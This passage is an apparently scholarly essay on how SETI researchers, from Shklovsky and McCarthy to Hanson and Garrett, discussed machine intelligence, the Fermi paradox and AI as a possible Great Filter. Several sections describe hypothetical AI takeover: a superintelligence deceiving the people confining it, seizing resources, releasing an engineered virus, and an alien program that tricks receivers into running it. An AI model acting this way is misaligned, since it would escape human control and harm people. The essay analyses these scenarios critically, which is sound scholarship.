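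The defence applies better to the equation than to the numbers people have put into it. Sagan's million civilisations and von Hoerner's 6,500 years were estimates, however tentative. Denning justifies them more kindly, suggesting that physical scientists can risk bold conjectures because experiments will show which are true, and that in SETI the test will come if the search succeeds. A prediction of our own extinction is different, because no one would be left to record that it had been right.

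## Machine intelligence in the SETI debates

In September 1965, *Soviet Life*, an English-language magazine that the Soviet government produced for American readers, published Shklovsky's warning that artificial intelligent beings could cause a fatal crisis. He did not say how the machines would cause it, but an article he wrote in 1960 helps explain why he expected civilisations to end.

The article, in the popular science journal *Priroda*, was the first Soviet publication on SETI. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Article spotlight* (2026), Shklovsky portrayed intelligence as an ordinary stage in the organisation of matter, after nebulae, stars, planets and life. He reasoned that everything that comes into being dies, including thinking matter. He called the time during which a world has thinking inhabitants its "psychozoic era", similar to the L that Drake introduced the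 following year. If the era lasted a million years on average, there might be only one or two such worlds within a hundred light years.

Shklovsky started from the belief that every civilisation ends, and saw intelligent machines as one possible cause. The AI extinction argument starts with what the machines would be like and concludes that extinction would follow. Doubt that thinking matter must die is therefore a reason to reject Shklovsky's view, but it does not weaken any of the five premises of the AI extinction argument.

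A year after the warning, Shklovskii and Sagan wrote much more cheerfully about artificial beings. In a passage of *Intelligent Life in the Universe* quoted by Charbonneau, they thought it very likely that people would one day make beings that "hardly differ from men, except for being significantly more advanced". These beings could improve themselves and would probably live much longer than we do. Charbonneau counts the passage as another case of projected anxiety, though its wording seems more hopeful than anxious.

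The passage already contains premise 1, that developers will build systems far more capable than people, and the self-improvement that Good had described in 1965. But it contains nothing like premise 2, because beings that hardly differ from us would presumably want much the same things. If that is right, their long lives would raise L. The two passages need not contradict each other, since the same invention could kill some civilisations and prolong the lives of others.

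### Minsky and the afternoon at Byurakan

The Soviet and American academies of sciences jointly organised the Byurakan conference of September 1971. The Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* lists 32 Soviet and 19 American participants, and a few from Britain, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Cyberneticists, linguists, archaeologists and historians attended as well as astronomers. The observatory's summary of the ten sessions does not list machine intelligence as a topic, but the programme was loose. In a July 1971 letter (Cornell University, 1971), Sagan told the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that the discussions would be "largely informal" and that the people named as initiators only had to start them off.

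The Armenian Weekly confirms that Marvin Minsky took part in the conference. The full record is the 428-page proceedings, *Communication with extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI)*, edited by Sagan (1973). Charbonneau's brief account of the afternoon on AI does not name the speakers, but Minsky had already published his views.

*The Mind of the Machine* quotes a 1966 passage in which Minsky called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He also didn't expect people always to be able to compete with them. He left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines", and whether we would want to. Either way, he expected the presence of superior beings to change human activities and aspirations completely.

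Minsky's view is closer to the present argument than anything in Shklovsky's warning. He held premise 1 and openly doubted that people would keep control, which is the core of premise 4. He did not discuss what goals the machines would have, and he predicted an upheaval, not extinction. He may also have thought the upheaval was close. In a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shaky, Darrach (1970) quoted him as forecasting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

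### McCarthy's possible minds

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in 1955, wrote the most careful treatment of the subject in the SETI literature of the time. He was much more cautious than Minsky had been in the *Life* article. He thought that some big problems were still unsolved and that the field might be as far from its goal as people before Newton were from spaceflight.

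McCarthy's essay began as part of a lecture series on interstellar communication at NASA's Ames Research Center in the summer of 1970. His outline from that July, *Artificial Intelligence and Interstellar Communication* (McCarthy, 1970), gave two reasons for inviting an AI specialist. The study of AI could broaden people's ideas about the forms intelligence might take, and the beings at the other end of a conversation might themselves be artificial. He wrote a fuller draft, *Possible Forms of Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1971), a year later. The printed version is a chapter of *Interstellar Communication*, the lecture volume edited by Ponnamperuma and Cameron (1974).

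McCarthy asked which features of intelligence any thinking being must share and which could differ. He concluded that the methods of intelligence depend more on the problem than on whether "a human being or a machine or a Martian" is solving it. A being that wants to discover physics by experiment has to follow much the same procedures as we do, though it may think faster or slower.

His evidence came from game-playing programs. A player who looks ahead has to consider moves, replies and replies to the replies, and the number of lines soon becomes enormous. A method called alpha-beta reduces it. Suppose one move leads to an even position, and you see that the opponent could answer a second move by winning your queen. You can reject the second move without checking the other replies, since they can't make it any better. Human players do this without thinking, but the first programmers of games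 did not realise it was necessary. With alpha-beta and quicker ways to recognise a decided game, a program for the board game kalah played better than any human its makers could find.

McCarthy inferred that some methods may be compulsory. He could not imagine an effective general game player, "human, alien, or machine", that did not use alpha-beta. He made a similar point about Go, which has 361 possible first moves and 360 replies to each. There are too many lines to follow them all, so human players divide the board into regions, study each one separately, then consider how the regions interact. He expected that programs would have to learn to do the same.

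The claim about alpha-beta was too strong. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, used a different kind of search to beat a leading alpha-beta program. Programs have also surpassed the best Go players without hand-written rules for dividing the board. But AlphaZero still searches ahead, so a weaker version of the claim survives, in which most methods fail on hard problems but several may work. An alien mind could therefore be stranger than McCarthy supposed and still be very good at physics.

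McCarthy saw much more room for difference in what he called motivational structure, or how a being's wants guide its actions. Many AI programs of the time stored a description of a goal, compared it with the present situation to find possible actions, predicted the results of those actions, and generated subgoals. Human beings are less orderly, since they have no single main goal and often wish they had a goal to want.

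He then described other possibilities. A very intelligent being might solve problems only as they arose, like a dog that eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty and otherwise lies down. Others might be curious and devote themselves to science and exploration. Some might have a drive to expand, and want to "convert as much of the universe as possible into their own substance". He thought all of these could be stable, though it was harder to see which of them could have evolved.

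### Where McCarthy stopped

Two ideas in the AI extinction argument, both named by Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), resemble McCarthy's. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. This makes premise 2 possible. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for premise 3, that survival and resources are useful for most goals.

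McCarthy came close to the orthogonality thesis. He separated how well a being thinks from what it wants, and gave examples of equally intelligent beings with very different wants. His claim was more modest than Bostrom's, since he said that motives may differ "considerably", not that almost any motive is possible. It was also broader in one respect, because Bostrom's thesis is about agents' final goals, while McCarthy doubted that humans have a final goal at all.

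McCarthy did not arrive at instrumental convergence, although he had most of what he needed for it. His programs generated subgoals, and he believed that problems dictate the methods for solving them. If so, beings with different aims that face the same obstacles should often choose the same subgoals. A being that only wanted to understand the universe would need bigger telescopes, more computers and the energy to run them, and it would have no obvious reason to stop at one planet. From the outside, it might look very much like a being with a drive to expand. McCarthy treated converting the universe as one unusual desire among several. In Minsky's later example, the purely intellectual goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis leads a machine to do the same thing.

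The dog-like being is a useful test of premise 3 because its wants can be satisfied, so however intelligent it is, it has little reason to gather resources beyond its next meal. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to beings that always prefer more of something, or that want ever more certainty of keeping what they have. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on how many of the minds people might build would resemble the dog. McCarthy's examples don't settle this, but they show he was thinking about a wider range of minds than proponents of the argument usually consider.

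His essay compares with the five premises as follows:

| Premise | In McCarthy's essay |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build systems vastly more capable than people | Yes: he thought it very likely, unless people decide against it |
| 2. Some systems will have goals that do not fit with human survival | In part: motives vary widely among possible minds, but he did not apply this to machines that people build |
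| 3. Most goals make self-preservation and resources useful | No: he had subgoals, but did not claim that different goals share them |
| 4. People will be unable to control such a system | No: he asked whether we would limit it or merge with it, as though the choice would be ours |
| 5. The system will push humanity aside | No: the expanding beings would leave little room for others, but he did not say so |

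The gap at premise 2 matters most. McCarthy considered a wide range of motives for aliens, but when he wrote about our own future machines, he asked how we would use them. He expected a machine of human ability to lead soon to far more capable ones, since faster computers with larger memories could then do more intellectual work than the whole human race. He also thought people might add artificial powers to their own until the intelligence resided "mainly in the artifact and only slightly in the original carcass". He did not write that our own machines might turn out like his expanding aliens, perhaps because it did not occur to him.

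He may have had a reason. The programs he and his colleagues wrote, or even contemplated writing, had simpler goals than people do, and programmers had chosen those goals. Someone who chooses a program's goal naturally worries more about whether the program will reach it than about whether it was the right one.

The 1971 draft also has an appendix, missing from the 1974 chapter, on whether intelligent beings could spread between the stars. Sceptics had considered a rocket that expels light, which needs the least propellant, and had shown that no engine could handle the power. McCarthy answered that a slower exhaust gives more thrust for the same power, so the best design is a compromise. He concluded that expansion to other solar systems would take a long time compared with a human life, but very little compared with how long life can last on a planet. He had described beings that would want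 to take over the universe and argued that they could travel through it, but he left others to ask why nobody appears to have done so.

### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had already asked what happens if the programmer chooses the wrong goal. In his 1960 *Science* paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in. In that case, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

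One of his examples was a general staff that trains a learning machine on war games and lets it decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its own survival. As in Bostrom's story of the machine with a mathematical problem, a goal that leaves something out is enough to cause disaster.

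Wiener relied on Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat its author. Samuel published a reply in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own, and produces nothing that people have not put in. But Wiener's concern did not depend on the machine having a will. He was worried about a machine that did exactly what its instructions implied when its makers had not worked out the implications. McCarthy discussed the same program in his essay but drew no moral from it. He reported that experts had studied its play and now beat it almost every time.

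I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

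Good's proviso raises the control problem, but he did not dwell on it. His paper opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 note in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should now be "extinction".

Wiener and Good supplied what Shklovsky and McCarthy lacked. Wiener explained how a machine could come to have a harmful purpose that nobody intended, and why people might be too slow to stop it. Good gave a reason to expect machines far more capable than humans. Neither stated premise 3 as a general claim. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008.

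Wiener came to the subject through factories, games and old stories about wishes that go wrong, and Good through computers and the design of neural networks. Neither came to it through astronomy, and McCarthy mentions neither of them in his essay. Cyberneticists were in the audience at Byurakan, but Wiener's and Good's work resembles the astronomers' remarks only because both groups reasoned in similar ways.

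### Destroyer, successor and alien

Machines played three roles in these discussions. In his 1965 sentence, Shklovsky presents them as a possible destroyer. In his book with Sagan, they look more like successors that carry a civilisation on in a more durable form. In McCarthy's 1970 outline, they are the aliens we might talk to.

The machine as alien has become the most popular of the three among SETI researchers. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, coined the term "postbiological universe" for one in which, as Charbonneau quotes him, "the majority of intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood intelligence". Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reports a similar view from Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, who thinks intelligent aliens are more likely to be machines than organisms.

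Shostak bases his prediction on how soon humans built AI after inventing radio. If a typical civilisation spends 200 years with radio before machines take over its work, and the machines then transmit for 10,000 years, machines account for about 98% of the time it spends transmitting. A listener who picks up its signal will almost certainly be hearing from them. The conclusion holds only if the machines survive for a long time and keep transmitting. It does not depend on whether they replaced their makers peacefully or killed them, so Shostak's prediction is compatible with Shklovsky's warning.

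Michael Arbib, a computer scientist who lectured in the same series as McCarthy, thought the difference between natural and artificial aliens hardly mattered. He wrote in *Minds and Millennia* that no single person could write a message worth sending to the stars. It would come from a network of many people and their computers, and the receivers would learn little by asking how much of the network was organic. He thought we might even have more in common with a humanlike robot than with many of the universe's organic beings. His view is reasonable if you only want to understand a message, but less so if you want to know what happened to the people who built the network's first computers.

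Many SETI researchers also expected any aliens we heard from to be better than us. Dick's *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* notes that they often concluded from the age of the universe that extraterrestrials must be "older and wiser". Age does make greater knowledge likely, but if McCarthy was right that motives can vary while methods converge, it is little evidence of kindness. Charbonneau recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2023 article for *Time*, likened the creation of superhuman AI to an encounter with an advanced alien civilisation. The comparison is apt in one respect, since in both cases people would face a capable mind and have no good reason to think it wanted what they did.

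### A program in the signal

The alien is also the destroyer in *A for Andromeda*, a story by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television producer John Elliot that the BBC broadcast in 1961, the year after Project Ozma. Astronomers receive a signal containing plans for a computer and a program to run on it. They build the machine, which works out a genetic code and uses it to create a young woman, Andromeda. She and the computer then develop military technology. The scientists are suspicious, but greed for the technology wins until the main characters realise that the computer is hostile and destroy it. Hoyle was one of the British scientists Sagan hoped would come to Byurakan, according to Sagan's letter from Cornell University.

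Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* traces the idea of a dangerous alien message from Hoyle to the present. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a message that carries an artificial intelligence. It tricks its hosts with promises of new opportunities, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys the hosts and uses the planet's resources to send the message on to others. Unlike Hoyle's visitor, which has little purpose beyond menace, Moravec's behaves like a virus and exists only to reproduce.

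The physicist Richard Carrigan later suggested that a signal might infect the computers that search for it. Programmers objected that computers keep data and programs in separate areas of memory, and that no alien could guess the design of a human programming language. In a second paper, Carrigan pointed out that the signal might instead lure people into building something dangerous. This version is much stronger, because the senders would only need people to cooperate and would not have to break into a computer they had never seen.

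Turchin describes how an alien civilisation might persuade others to run a program it transmits. The senders begin with a beacon, such as a star that flickers in an obviously artificial way, to attract astronomers' attention. Near it they place a weaker transmitter that repeats a long string of ones and zeros. The string encodes pictures, because eyes have evolved many times on Earth and probably elsewhere. Pictures of radio parts beside symbols teach the receivers to read circuit diagrams, and the diagrams describe a simple computer. Nobody would need to build it, since a modern computer could simulate it. The senders then transmit the program and offer a reason to run it: a cure for disease, power over rival nations, protection from an enemy or access to a galactic library.

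Only one recipient has to take the bait. If the message became public, thousands of people could run the program, and some would do it out of curiosity. If it stayed secret, governments would fear that a rival might run it first. Turchin then relies on Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument that a much more intelligent system could deceive the people trying to confine it. The system would gain control of factories and materials, and might take Earth apart to build a new transmitter.

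The size of the program is a weak point. Turchin gives 100 bits a second as an example transmission rate and cites Carrigan's estimate that a human mind comes to about a gigabyte. A gigabyte would arrive in about two and a half years at that rate, which is practical. But an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 2,500 years. The senders would need either a much faster link or a small program that could learn the rest after it arrived. Turchin assumes the small program, but nobody knows how small one could be.

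He also argues that hostile messages, if they exist, would be common. Earth devotes about a hundred-millionth of its resources to sending messages to the stars. A world taken over by a self-copying message might devote a large share of its resources to sending it, perhaps ten million times as much as we do. That world would send as many signals as ten million healthy ones, so a listener would be as likely to hear from it first as from any of those ten million. The calculation assumes that healthy civilisations transmit as little as we do. If they transmitted a hundred times as much, the odds of hearing from one of them first would be a hundred to one.

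This gives an answer to McCarthy's question about which motives could have evolved. Messages that lead their receivers to send copies will spread, unlike those that merely destroy them, so after many rounds the messages in circulation will be good at getting themselves copied. This also replaces premise 3 of the AI extinction argument. The program seeks resources because messages that did not lead to more transmitters have died out, so the argument does not have to show that most goals require resources. Premise 2 is also easy to support, since no human would have chosen the goal. Premise 4 is no easier to support, and the argument also requires that somebody out there is sending messages.

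Turchin adds that civilisations must be close enough for signals to arrive but too far apart for the senders to travel instead, so he thinks the danger is greatest between galaxies. He admits that the right combination of conditions is not very probable. Shostak told him he knew of the risk and did not regard it as serious. Alan Penny has argued that since nobody can estimate the probability, there is no reason to stop listening. That seems hasty, because people often take precautions against dangers they can't quantify. But it is a fair reply to anyone who wants to end the search altogether, since many things would have to go wrong for a signal to do harm.

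A message from space might also help us. Turchin supposes that civilisations like ours have only a 1% chance of survival, and that a program sent from space has a 50% chance of saving us and a 50% chance of killing us. Running it would then raise our chance of survival fiftyfold. But the 50% estimate would be very hard to justify, because the main evidence that the program was friendly would come from the senders, and hostile senders would have every reason to provide the same evidence.

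Turchin therefore recommends that astronomers keep the content and position of any signal secret, run no program they find in it, and jam it if it looks dangerous. He would prefer to postpone the search until humanity has a powerful AI of its own to act as an antivirus. The physicist Alexander Panov told him that postponement would not work and that a single, controlled international programme would be safer. Turchin concedes that an alien program with millions of years of development behind it might also defeat our AI. A more immediate difficulty is that his plan depends on people building a superintelligent system that stays on their side, and the AI extinction argument gives reasons to doubt that they can.

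## The silent sky as evidence about our future

If even one of McCarthy's expanding civilisations had arisen early in the Galaxy's history, it would have had billions of years to reach Earth. In his 1973 paper, von Hoerner also asked "Where is everybody?" and considered four answers. Intelligent life may be very rare, or it may soon lose interest in technology. Crises may destroy civilisations or leave the survivors stagnant. Or there may be many signs of life that astronomers have not looked for or have not understood.

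Enrico Fermi asked where the aliens were during a lunchtime conversation in 1950, but he did not make the argument that now carries his name. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, Fermi did not doubt that aliens might exist. He supposed that travel between the stars was not feasible, or that nobody had found Earth. The astronomer Michael Hart later used the question to argue that nobody is out there, and 23 years after that the economist Robin Hanson used it to make an argument about human survival.

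### Hart's Fact A and Tipler's machines

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. If there were others in the Galaxy, he reasoned, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonised it, as people colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded, they do not exist. Hart knew that this argument was too quick, so he used most of the paper to try to rule out other explanations of Fact A.

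One explanation for the absence of aliens on Earth is that the journey is too hard. But Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and slow down again. The crew could sleep through the voyage or raise new generations on board, or robots could carry frozen embryos. Another explanation is that the travellers have not had time to arrive. But if every colony sends out expeditions, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the colonists pause between voyages. The Galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, so this explanation works only if the first starfaring species appeared within the last two million years.

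Hart's most influential argument was his answer to explanations based on behaviour, such as that aliens prefer contemplation, treat Earth as a wildlife preserve, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Any of these could explain why one civilisation never came, but to explain Fact A, the absence of aliens on Earth, it would have to hold for every civilisation in the Galaxy throughout its history. Hart granted that one or two civilisations might have blown themselves up, but not all of 10,000. By this standard, even von Hoerner's 65% rate of early self-destruction does little to explain Fact A.

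Hart's conclusion was cheerful for humanity. He thought we were probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy and that cultures descended from ours would occupy most of its habitable planets.

The physicist Frank Tipler made the argument harder to rebut. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, relied on probes that use the raw materials of each star system to build copies of themselves, which then travel on to the next, so a civilisation would need to launch only a few. According to Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler replaced Hart's humanoid colonists with machines to avoid the cost and fragility of humanoids.

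Sagan and the astronomer William Newman replied that self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection, so advanced civilisations might refuse to build them. This explanation requires every civilisation to be equally prudent, a weakness that Hart had pointed out. People are not showing such prudence. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes his work towards printing electric motors and electronics from materials found in space, and argues that any technically able species would do the same.

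Later estimates, cited in Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), strengthen the argument. They suggest that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is nearly two billion years older than ours, a far longer head start than the 1 to 100 million years a civilisation would need to cross the Galaxy. But Fact A is less secure than Hart thought if the visitors could be small machines. Ellery notes that a spacecraft has mapped the Moon at half-metre resolution without revealing any artefacts, but that nobody has surveyed the solar system finely enough to exclude undetected probes.

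### Hanson's Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what the silence implies about the steps that humanity has yet to take. His argument runs as follows:

1. Life spreads into every niche it can reach. Most members of a species may be happy to stay at home, but it takes only a few to fill a new niche.
2. Travel between the stars looks feasible. Machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might manage it within a few centuries.
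3. Expanding life would alter planets and stars on a scale that we could see.
4. Everything we see looks natural.
5. So, of the billion trillion stars in our past universe, none has given rise to life that went on to expand in this way.

We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must make it extremely unlikely that dead matter gives rise to a civilisation that spreads among the stars. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. He listed nine steps on the path: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. If the filter lies in the steps we have already passed, we have been extremely lucky and may still be able to expand. If those steps were easy, almost every civilisation that reaches our stage must fail to expand, and we should expect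 to fail too.

Critics usually attack premise 1, arguing that a species that controls its own genes might choose to stop expanding. Hanson replied that crabgrass spreads without having a purpose, and that whatever creatures want, those whose wants lead to the most reproduction end up dominating. He argued that a civilisation could escape this only through global control over reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas. Such control would closely resemble the stagnation von Hoerner feared, and it could explain the silence only if practically every surviving civilisation ended up with it.

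Hanson illustrated how large the filter must be with eleven steps, each with a 1% chance of success on average. Together they would let through one star in 10²², which would probably leave a universe of 10²¹ stars empty. One step is "humanity either succeeding or destroying itself soon", so an even spread would give us a 1% chance of success. But Hanson did not think the filter had to be evenly spread, and he expected most of it to lie in the evolution of life and intelligence.

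A filter ahead of us need not mean extinction, since it could be anything that stops a civilisation from spreading, including a permanent ban on colonisation. A temporary collapse is too brief to count. *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (Centauri Dreams, 2008), which describes a 2008 article by Bostrom, gives the example of the fall of Rome. Europe took about a thousand years to recover, a short time for a civilisation that might last millions of years.

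### What life on Mars would do to the odds

Hanson argues that finding aliens would probably be bad news, because it would show that reaching our stage is easy, which makes a filter ahead of us more likely. This is compatible with Sagan's point that a signal would have come from a civilisation that had survived its dangerous early period. An old civilisation that sends signals but has never spread would show that long survival is possible and expansion is not.

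Even microbes would be bad news, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose you are 80% confident that the filter is at the origin of life and 20% confident that it is ahead of us. If life hardly ever begins, the chance that it began separately on Mars might be 0.1%. If it begins easily, the chance might be 10%, since Mars may never have been very suitable. A rover then finds Martian microbes whose chemistry shows that they share no ancestor with us. This discovery is a hundred times more likely if the filter is ahead, so it turns odds of four to one against a filter ahead into odds of 25 to one in favour, a probability of 96%.

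This overstates the damage, because the filter could also be at one of the other steps behind us, such as the appearance of complex cells. Martian microbes would not count against that possibility. If you split the 80% evenly, the result is much milder:

| Where the filter is | Probability before | Chance of a separate origin of life on Mars | Probability after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the origin of life | 40% | 0.1% | 1% |
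| At a later step that we have passed | 40% | 10% | 66% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 10% | 33% |

Suppose also that humanity has an even chance of a long future if the filter is behind us and almost none if it is ahead. The discovery would then reduce our chances from 40% to about 33%. A fossil of a Martian animal would be much worse, since it would rule out most of the steps in the middle row as candidates for the filter. A thorough search that found nothing would reduce the probability of a filter ahead only slightly, from 20% to 19%.

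The microbes would have to have originated independently of life on Earth. Meteorites can carry rock between Mars and Earth, and Hanson noted that if they also carried life, we would learn little from the discovery. We could be much more confident that life around another star arose independently. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, welcomes the reported signs of biological activity on the planet K2-18b as an exciting hint that life is common. Other astronomers dispute the signal, but if it were real, it would be cause for worry under Hanson's argument.

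Many astronomers thought we already had evidence that life starts easily. Sagan had taken life to be nearly certain on a suitable planet because it arose so quickly on Earth. Hanson showed the flaw in this inference by imagining a burglar with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar almost always fails, but in the rare cases where he opens all five, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, anyone able to study the question lives on a planet where every step needed for intelligent life happened in time. Life's quick start on Earth is therefore weak evidence of how easily life starts.

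### Garrett's filter and the problem of exceptions

AI entered the discussion before Hanson had finalised his paper. In September 1996 a correspondent named Hara Ra suggested on an internet mailing list that the filter might lie ahead, and that everything might depend on whether AIs were benevolent and could contain ruthless systems. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter* that a filter ahead would leave us one chance in 10²⁰ of ever expanding, and that people who believed this should become "obsessively focused" on avoiding disasters.

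The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has since made the fullest case. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI can improve within decades because it is mainly a problem of computation. A self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries because it has to overcome a hostile environment and limits of energy and materials. Every civilisation would therefore face superintelligent AI while it still lived on one planet.

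At that point, Garrett sees two main ways a civilisation could die out. Rival powers might hand military decisions to AI and slide into a nuclear war much bigger than anyone intended. Or a superintelligent system might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release an engineered virus. Survivors on other planets could learn from the disaster. Without such settlements, he puts L at 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, one new civilisation appears in the Galaxy per century, so only one or two exist at a time. Radio searches would be very unlikely to find them.

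This is a reasonable explanation of why radio telescopes have detected nothing, but it doesn't explain Fact A. One new civilisation per century adds up to 100 million over the Galaxy's history. If just one of them had lasted a billion years, it would have had ample time to fill the Galaxy, yet it would have added only ten years to the average lifetime, L. A handful of exceptions would barely change L, but the Great Filter is the claim that there have been almost none. Garrett's estimate of L could therefore be right even if one of the survivors had colonised the Galaxy long ago.

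*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* explains how a short L could produce a filter. In its model, every civilisation runs the same constant risk each year from the people, or possibly machines, able to destroy it. If half of a group of civilisations die in some period, half of the rest die in the next, and after 80 periods only about one in 10²⁴ is left. The argument is weaker because this takes a long time. With an average lifetime of 200 years, about 670,000 of Garrett's 100 million civilisations would last a thousand years, and it would take around 3,700 years to get down to one. For the filter to work, none of them could found a lasting settlement elsewhere in that time, though we went from the first radio transmissions to the Moon in less than a century.

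Garrett could answer that most of the danger comes when superintelligence arrives, and that almost no civilisation survives it. But the death rate would have to be well above 99%, because 99% would still leave a million civilisations. Irving's 50% is among the highest estimates of AI risk from a specialist, and it would leave 50 million. Even very strong fear of AI on Earth is therefore not enough to show that AI is the Great Filter.

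He concludes that humanity urgently needs strict global regulation of AI, though he admits that this may be impossible to achieve. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with his explanation for the silence. If AI has stopped practically every civilisation in the Galaxy, it has presumably also stopped those that saw the danger and passed laws, which gives us less reason to think that regulation will save us.

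### If the machines survive their makers

A more basic objection is that extinction by AI would not explain the silence, because an AI that killed its makers would still exist and could travel. Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration". Hanson's argument already included machine intelligences among the likely colonists. *SETI in 2020* (Wright, 2021) describes Alex De Visscher's argument, based on the Drake equation, that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones in the Galaxy.

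The objection is strongest against the kind of AI that the extinction argument describes. Under premise 3, the system acquires resources, and there are far more of them outside the solar system than in it. Bostrom's machine, which turned the solar system into a calculator, would have little reason to stop there. AI could be the filter only if, in practically every case, it destroyed its makers and then failed to expand.

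An AI might die with its makers. In Garrett's war scenario the artificial civilisation is destroyed along with the biological one, and an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would not survive an engineered plague for long. This is plausible for early AI systems, but it covers accidents and misuse rather than a system that can do without us. To explain the silent sky, the catastrophe would also have to strike every civilisation before it built self-sufficient machines, and leave nobody able to try again.

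In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes falling birth rates as the filter and suggests that machines will remain tools that stop working once their makers are gone. He adds that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonising the universe. But colonisation has little to do with consciousness. A probe that builds copies of itself needs working instructions, much like Hanson's crabgrass. We would also see no machines if nobody else had ever existed to build them.

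A more interesting suggestion is that advanced AI stays at home by choice. Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand their strategic decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see no point in a Galactic expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees that prestige is no reason to expand but replies that even a cautious AI would want backups. By his estimate, a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a large power station generates in half a day. That is little energy to spend on protection against losing everything in a single disaster. Popov's argument also has to apply to every AI, whatever its goals, because even if most were like McCarthy's dog-like mind and stayed at home, one expansionist among millions would be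 enough to fill the Galaxy.

Ivliev thinks the expansion would be quiet, with small probes that hibernate, use little power and leave planets alone. Astronomers have surveyed about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from civilisations using most of their starlight and found no clear case, but that survey could not have detected a few probes per star. Quiet machines are the easiest reply to test, because we can search the Moon and the asteroids for them. Ivliev does not think they are here, and he concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed AI-run industry in space, since at least one would have sent probes. That puts the filter before this stage, which he guesses humanity could reach in 50 to 200 years. AI might then be the filter only in a narrow window, when it is capable enough to end a civilisation but not yet able to run one.

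The expansion might instead be too fast for us to see coming. Hanson expected colonists to spread at close to the speed of light, so the first evidence of them would arrive only shortly before they did. Since nobody like us could evolve in a region they had already taken over, everyone who asks Fermi's question lives somewhere they have not reached. Hanson later developed this idea with colleagues as the "grabby aliens" model. It is the best of the replies, but it works only if expanding civilisations are rare enough to leave a galaxy untouched for billions of years, and something other than AI must explain that rarity.

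### An empty galaxy without a paradox

All these explanations assume that the silence is surprising. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it seems surprising only because people put single numbers into the Drake equation instead of ranges.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The probability of finding none is then less than one in 10⁴³, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain. But if you let each factor vary over its range, 21% of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilisations because a minority of very crowded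 galaxies raise it, much as a few long-lived civilisations raise Sagan's average lifetime.

The real uncertainties are far larger. Nobody knows how life began, and the three authors argue that its rate of appearance could plausibly vary by scores of orders of magnitude. Using their own ranges for all the factors, they found an average of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy but a 52% chance that it contains none besides ours, and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then adjusted these figures for different kinds of silence:

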